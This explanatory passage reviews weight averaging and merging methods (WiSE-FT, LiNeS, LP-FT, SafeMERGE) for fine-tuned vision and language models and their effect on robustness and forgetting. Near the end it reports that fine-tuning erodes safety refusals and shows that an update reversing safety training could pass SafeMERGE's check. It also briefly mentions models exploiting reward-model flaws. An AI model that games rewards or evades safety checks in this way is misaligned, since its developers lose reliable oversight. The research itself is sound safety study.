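Suppose the owner of a ViT-B/16 tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way can't retrain it and doesn't want to lose any ImageNet accuracy. In Wortsman and colleagues' results for such a model, α = 0.5 beat ordinary tuning by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 9.2 points under distribution shift, while α = 0.40 lowered ImageNet accuracy. The owner should therefore choose α = 0.5.

LiNeS with a = b = 0.5, followed by α = 0.67, is worth testing as an alternative if some labelled shifted images are available. Without them, the owner can't tell which edit is more robust, and plain WiSE-FT has the longer track record.

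If the model must also retain its performance on other tasks, LiNeS is the better starting point. The owner can choose γ using validation data from the fine-tuning task and a few of the others. A model trained with a feature penalty may need no averaging, so it also helps to know how the model was trained.

If there is enough compute to retrain, a sensible first run is ordinary fine-tuning from a caption classifier, followed by WiSE-FT. This gives a baseline that any robust method has to beat. If there is time for a second run, the squared feature penalty is a good candidate because it is simpler than SAE-FT and nearly as accurate on the ImageNet shifts. The new model is best compared with the WiSE-FT model of equal ImageNet accuracy.

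The expected gain depends on the model and the goal. On ViT-B/16, the published curves suggest a gain of up to 2.6 points under shift if the user needs high ImageNet accuracy. On ViT-L/14, SAE-FT led WiSE-FT by only 0.4 points on ImageNet and 0.2 under shift, which hardly justifies another long run. For new wildlife sites, SAE-FT looks more promising than the squared penalty, though its lead has a large uncertainty. A user mainly concerned about forgetting can lower the learning rate in the shallow layers during the ordinary run, which takes no extra compute.

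Some networks have no text encoder, so θ₀ has no classifier for the new labels and can't be used zero-shot. LP-FT suits this case because it trains a classifier before tuning the rest of the network. A feature penalty also works because it compares only image features. LiNeS can still scale the update to each block if it leaves the new classifier's weights unscaled.

LP-FT also allows a form of weight averaging, because after its first stage the network has its pre-trained layers and a trained classifier and can already make predictions for the task. The user can save this intermediate model and later interpolate between it and the final one. Error along the line is likely to be low because the two models share most of their training, but the user should confirm this by testing the α grid on reference data. A user with compute for more runs can start them all from the intermediate model and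 average the results as a soup, which avoids the mismatch between randomly initialised classifiers.

Other users whose model has a text encoder but a very low zero-shot score, as CLIP does on iWildCam, should first try better captions, which require no training. If the score stays low, they can train the classifier on frozen features and use that model in place of the zero-shot one, both as the starting point for fine-tuning and as the α = 0 endpoint for weight interpolation.

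## Applying the methods to fine-tuned language models

The weight edits work on language models unchanged, because they need only two sets of weights with the same names and shapes. Testing the edited model is harder. A language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A program or a second model also has to find the answer in the text and grade it.

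When further training changes a model's answering style, grading can make it look as if the model has lost knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of language models before and after further training. Some models trained on code put their answers to general-knowledge questions inside code, which made the answers hard to extract. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

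The choice of θ₀ also matters. Developers often publish both a base model, which is trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests and, usually, to refuse dangerous ones. Fine-tuning can start from either, but only a model that starts from the instruction-tuned version can lose these behaviours.

A shifted test may use new subjects, harder problems, or requests unrelated to the tuning task. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested new subjects in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They assigned an animal to each continent and tuned models on sentences that linked some places to their continent's animal, such as Paris to the crab, but did not state the rule. They then checked whether the models also linked Munich to the crab.

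All eleven models learned every place in the tuning data, but success on new subjects varied across the 70 relations tested. It was higher when a linear classifier could easily decode the original fact (here, the continent) from the pre-trained model's activations, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. Whether the model could recall the fact was a weaker predictor. As with CLIP and sketches, performance on unseen cases seems to depend heavily on what the model learned in pre-training.

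### Averaging checkpoints for mathematical reasoning

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied a version of WiSE-FT to mathematics. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased questions with worked solutions. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

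They then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. If ρ is the share of correct solutions to a problem, then

Pass@1 = ρ and Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It is the best accuracy a user could reach by sampling k solutions and picking one, for example by majority vote or with a model that scores solutions.

During tuning, Pass@1 kept rising while Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

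| Checkpoint | ρ on problem A | ρ on problem B | Mean Pass@1 | Mean Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Late | 95% | 15% | 55% | 74% |

The late checkpoint is better on average but keeps repeating the same mistake on problem B, so extra attempts help less. Dang and colleagues found this loss of variety in the real models, which converged towards a single line of reasoning per problem. For k of 2 or more, they derive the bound

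mean Pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean error)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2)

where the error on a problem is 1 − ρ. In the example, the mean error falls from 0.50 to 0.45, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.16.

Their remedy averages the final weights equally with those from the end of the first epoch, whereas ordinary WiSE-FT averages the final weights with θ₀. The averaged model therefore keeps the whole update from the first epoch and half of the later changes. For a range of mixing coefficients, it had higher Pass@1 than the final checkpoint and higher Pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from MATH, it did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when a majority vote or a scoring model chose among several solutions.

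Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, also makes solutions more varied. But it lowered average accuracy, while weight averaging reduced both the mean error and the variance. Dang and colleagues suspect that long fine-tuning makes the model too confident in one solution. Lin and colleagues found similar overconfidence in fine-tuned CLIP models, so the two benefits of averaging may have a common cause.

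### The effect on later reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts by making successful ones more likely. Dang and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. If every solution in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success, while one that solves it 10% of the time has a 57% chance.

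Training from the averaged model gave higher Pass@1 with less data than training from the final checkpoint. It also worked better than training from an early checkpoint chosen for its high Pass@4.

Dang and colleagues also analysed a much simpler learner that chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning eventually settles on a single good answer. With a KL penalty towards the starting model, the good answers keep their original proportions. In this simplified setting, the penalty can preserve variety but can't restore it, which is a reason to average the weights before reinforcement learning starts.

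Most of these tests did not involve a distribution shift. GSM8K and MATH500 come from the same sources as the tuning questions, so they measure reference accuracy. The exception is an experiment in which Dang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions. They tested it on AIME24, the 2024 problems from an American school competition, and describe this test as out-of-distribution. Averaging the final checkpoint with the third-epoch checkpoint improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k.

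This shift is fairly mild, since the tuning data also contain mathematics. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The study is good evidence that averaging preserves variety, but weak evidence that it improves accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### LiNeS on T5-large

T5-large has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Wang and colleagues took versions that other researchers had tuned on eight question-answering tasks and applied LiNeS to one stack or both. Scaling only the decoder preserved full accuracy on the tuned task and slightly improved accuracy on the control tasks. Scaling the encoder, alone or with the decoder, reduced accuracy on the tuned task.

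This result fits poorly with the reasoning behind LiNeS. The network's shallowest layers are at the bottom of the encoder, and shrinking their updates was harmful. Even the first decoder block can use the encoder's finished output, so shallow decoder layers are not as close to the raw text as CLIP's first block is to the image. Depth may therefore mean something different in this architecture.

The experiment also had no forgetting to repair. Unlike in the CLIP experiments, fine-tuning on one question-answering task raised accuracy on the others above the pre-trained level, perhaps because all eight tasks require similar answers. The experiment shows that LiNeS can be harmless in the decoder, but provides little evidence about whether it prevents forgetting in language models.

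Wang and colleagues then merged T5 models tuned on different tasks and applied LiNeS to the merged decoder. They tested LiNeS with task arithmetic and two more selective merging methods. Ties-Merging drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, while Consensus Merging drops changes that matter to at most one task.

| Average accuracy, without → with LiNeS (%) | 7 language tasks | 8 question-answering tasks | 11 tasks from both sets |
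|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 71.9 → 76.4 | 63.8 → 67.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| Ties-Merging | 71.6 → 72.0 | 63.0 → 66.0 | 64.0 → 66.4 |
| Consensus Merging | 73.5 → 75.4 | 68.6 → 69.3 | 67.5 → 67.5 |

Across the nine comparisons, LiNeS raised average accuracy by a mean of 2.1 points and never lowered it. But the benchmarks overlap, since the first two share four tasks and the third combines them. Wang and colleagues also chose to scale only the decoder after experiments on the eight question-answering tasks. All nine comparisons measure accuracy on tasks used for tuning, so none tests generalisation under distribution shift.

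### LiNeS on Llama-2 with two rewards

The largest model in the LiNeS experiments is Llama-2 7B. Wang and colleagues first tuned it to summarise Reddit posts, which gave weights θ_SFT. They then used reinforcement learning to train two versions with LoRA. One maximised a score for human preference and the other a score for faithfulness to the original post. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the changes from θ_SFT, the merged model is

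θ_SFT + λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two rewards. This is an existing method called Rewarded Soups. Wang and colleagues applied LiNeS to the combined update with a = b = 1. On 1,000 test posts, the resulting curve of the two rewards lay above the plain one for every balance they tested.

With these settings, LiNeS enlarges the update by an average factor of 1.5, while the baseline leaves it unscaled. The larger update alone might raise both rewards, even if the scaling didn't vary with depth. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, scaling every layer by 1.5.

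The test also uses the same task and the same two reward models as the training. A higher reward doesn't always mean a better summary, because models can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model. The result shows that LiNeS can be applied to a model of this size, but it isn't evidence about how the method performs on shifted data or affects forgetting.

### A clinical model that gained instruction following

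Merging a specialised language model with a general one is a common way to recover general skills, though *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this use of merging as perhaps less systematically studied than others. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a positive result in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*. They merged GatorTronLlama, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on medical text, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

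GatorTronLlama averaged 69.0% on a set of medical question-answering tests but only 22.4% on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The Instruct model scored 68.5% on the medical tests and 52.5% on IFEval. A merged model with 70% of the mix from Instruct scored 69.7% and 51.7%. Another with 40% from Instruct had the highest medical average, 70.4%.

The merge clearly gave the clinical model an ability it lacked. Whether it reversed forgetting is less clear, because GatorTronLlama started from the base version of Llama, which had never had the Instruct training. If τ_c and τ_i are the changes from the base model to the clinical and Instruct models, linear merging gives

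θ₀ + (1 − α)τ_c + ατ_i

which combines two specialised models, unlike WiSE-FT. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) uses a design closer to WiSE-FT, in which instruction-tuned models receive further medical training and are then merged with their original versions.

The medical tests are also a weak measure of how much medical ability merging might lose, since the clinical model scored only half a point above the general one. The best mixture's medical average is 1.4 points above the clinical model's, but Lyu and colleagues chose that mixture from 18 using the same tests.

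Nine of these merges took 40 minutes in total, whereas instruction-tuning GatorTronLlama on 409,593 examples took more than 18 hours. Lyu and colleagues then tuned the merged models on five clinical writing tasks, such as summarising radiology reports. The best-performing merge beat the unmerged clinical model on all five. On radiology reports, it needed 64 examples to match the clinical model tuned on 256. The scores measure similarity to reference texts, so they don't show whether the reports were medically correct.

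This merge used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω)·θ_c + sin(tΩ)·θ_i] / sin Ω

Here θ_c and θ_i are the clinical and Instruct weights, Ω is the angle between them, and t is the Instruct share. A linear merge did worse than the unmerged model on two of the five writing tasks and equalled it on another. The shape of the path probably doesn't explain this, because two descendants of one base model are likely to have nearly parallel weights. At an angle of 10° and t = 0.5, SLERP gives each model a share of 0.502, compared with 0.5 in a linear merge. The two merges also used different mixtures (40% and 50% Instruct), and variation between tuning runs may account for the rest.

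### Where merging failed to prevent forgetting

Harmon and colleagues tested merging on three 7-billion-parameter models and concluded that it does not reliably reduce forgetting. They measured forgetting for individual questions because average accuracy stays the same if a model learns one fact and forgets another.

Raw forgetting is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a change and wrongly after it. Backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from lucky guesses. With k options and accuracies p before and q after, guessing alone should produce a forgetting rate of

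(1 − p)/(k − 1) · (1 − q)

which Harmon and colleagues subtract. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions is 70% both before and after, but 12% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 3%, so adjusted forgetting is 9%, although the average shows no loss at all.

The correction assumes that a model either answers a question correctly every time or guesses at random. This assumption fails when the model does better than chance but is not always right. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, two independent runs of the same unchanged model would show 24% raw forgetting, and the correction would remove only five percentage points. But such noise would produce equal amounts of forgetting and backward transfer, so a large difference between the two is still informative.

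Harmon and colleagues averaged each tuned model with an earlier version, using linear interpolation and SLERP. They mainly compare the merged model with the tuned one, so forgetting here means correct answers lost through merging, and backward transfer means correct answers gained. They define moderate forgetting as 10–20%.

| Study | Weights averaged | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Early and late checkpoints of one tuning run | Pass@1 and Pass@k in mathematics | Both improved |
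| Lyu and colleagues | Clinical and Instruct models from one base | Medical average and IFEval | Instruction following almost matched Instruct |
| Harmon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5 base | Changes on single questions | Moderate forgetting, little backward transfer |
| Harmon and colleagues | OpenThinker-7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct | Changes on single questions | Small overall gain, moderate forgetting |
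| Harmon and colleagues | OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct | Changes on single questions | Severe loss |

For the coding model and OpenThinker3, even a small share of the earlier weights lowered performance. This suggests that error rises along the line between the two models, so the basic condition for weight averaging fails. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints had drifted further apart than those in most merging studies. Dang and colleagues averaged much closer checkpoints, two epochs apart in the AIME24 experiment. Lyu and colleagues successfully merged a model after extensive medical training, so distance can't be the only factor, but they don't report how far its weights had moved.

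The choice of partner could also matter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a skill that the clinical model lacked, whereas the Qwen2.5 base model had no instruction training to add to the coding model. This doesn't explain the failure of OpenThinker3, whose partner was instruction-tuned.

The findings disagree partly because they rest on different measures. An average would show only that OpenThinker-7B improved slightly after merging, but the model also got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Lyu and colleagues report only averages, so their merged models may have lost some medical knowledge while gaining more. Sampling noise may explain some of OpenThinker-7B's apparent forgetting, but it is a less likely explanation for the coding model, which lost many correct answers and gained few.

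Harmon and colleagues also suggest that two checkpoints may be too few to merge, since earlier studies often merged eight or more. But Dang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both got good results with two. As with WiSE-FT, measuring accuracy at several values of α shows whether two models are close enough for averaging to work.

### Restoring safety training layer by layer

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the tuning data are harmless. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tuned four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on either school mathematics or medical questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuning on mathematics raised the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of dangerous requests, from 11.3% to 28.3%. The model's IFEval score fell by only 0.2 points, so a test of general skills would not have revealed the problem.

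SafeMERGE repairs only some of the layers:

1. Train a second LoRA update on examples of dangerous requests with safe answers. One such update can serve many tuning tasks.
2. For each layer, compute V, the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. V is meant to represent the layer's safety training.
3. Project the layer's tuned update Δ_f onto the directions in V, using C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, and compute the cosine between Δ_f and CΔ_f.
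4. If the cosine is below a threshold, replace the update with αΔ_f + (1 − α)Δ_s, where Δ_s is the safety update. Otherwise keep Δ_f.

If Δ_s were zero, the fourth step would be WiSE-FT on a single layer. Suppose V is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.7. An update of (0.6, 0.8) projects to (0.6, 0) and has a cosine of 0.6, so SafeMERGE mixes in the safety update. SafeMERGE leaves an update of (0.8, 0.6) unchanged because its cosine is 0.8.

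Under the formula, an update that directly undoes the safety training can pass the test, although Djuhera and colleagues say that the rule also catches updates opposed to the safety direction. The update (−0.8, 0.6), for example, also has a cosine of 0.8, because the projection reverses along with the update.

SafeMERGE nevertheless worked well in practice. The table averages the published results over all eight combinations of model and task:

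| Method | Accuracy on the tuned task (%) | Harmful answers on DirectHarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.3 | 23.2 |
| SafeInstruct (safety examples added to the tuning data) | 70.3 | 12.0 |
| RESTA (subtracts an unsafe model's update) | 62.4 | 13.4 |
| RESTA-Instruct (merges all weights with an instruct model) | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| SafeLoRA (projects updates onto the safety directions) | 71.0 | 16.4 |
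| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 |

Changing only selected layers preserved more task accuracy than merging them all. The comparison between SafeMERGE and SafeInstruct is the most useful here because it sets a weight edit against a change to the training run. SafeMERGE's rate of harmful answers was 3.1 points lower, and its task accuracy was slightly higher. But SafeMERGE also needs safety data and a second training run, so its advantage doesn't come from weight editing alone. Djuhera and colleagues also chose the safety update from several candidates by its harmfulness score, which may have favoured their method.

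Models treated with SafeMERGE gave fewer harmful answers than the original models, so the method added to their safety training as well as restoring it. This could make a model refuse harmless requests more often, which the main comparison doesn't measure.

The criterion for choosing layers made a large difference. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers of Llama-3.1 by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, mathematics accuracy fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and 17.4% of answers on DirectHarm were still harmful. As in the SPD experiments, the size of a weight change poorly predicted whether it did damage. LiNeS chooses by depth, but the paper doesn't compare that rule with cosine similarity.

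Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause unwanted behaviour outside that task, such as harmful advice on subjects unrelated to the tuning data. No published experiment seems to have directly compared post-hoc weight edits with training penalties on this problem.
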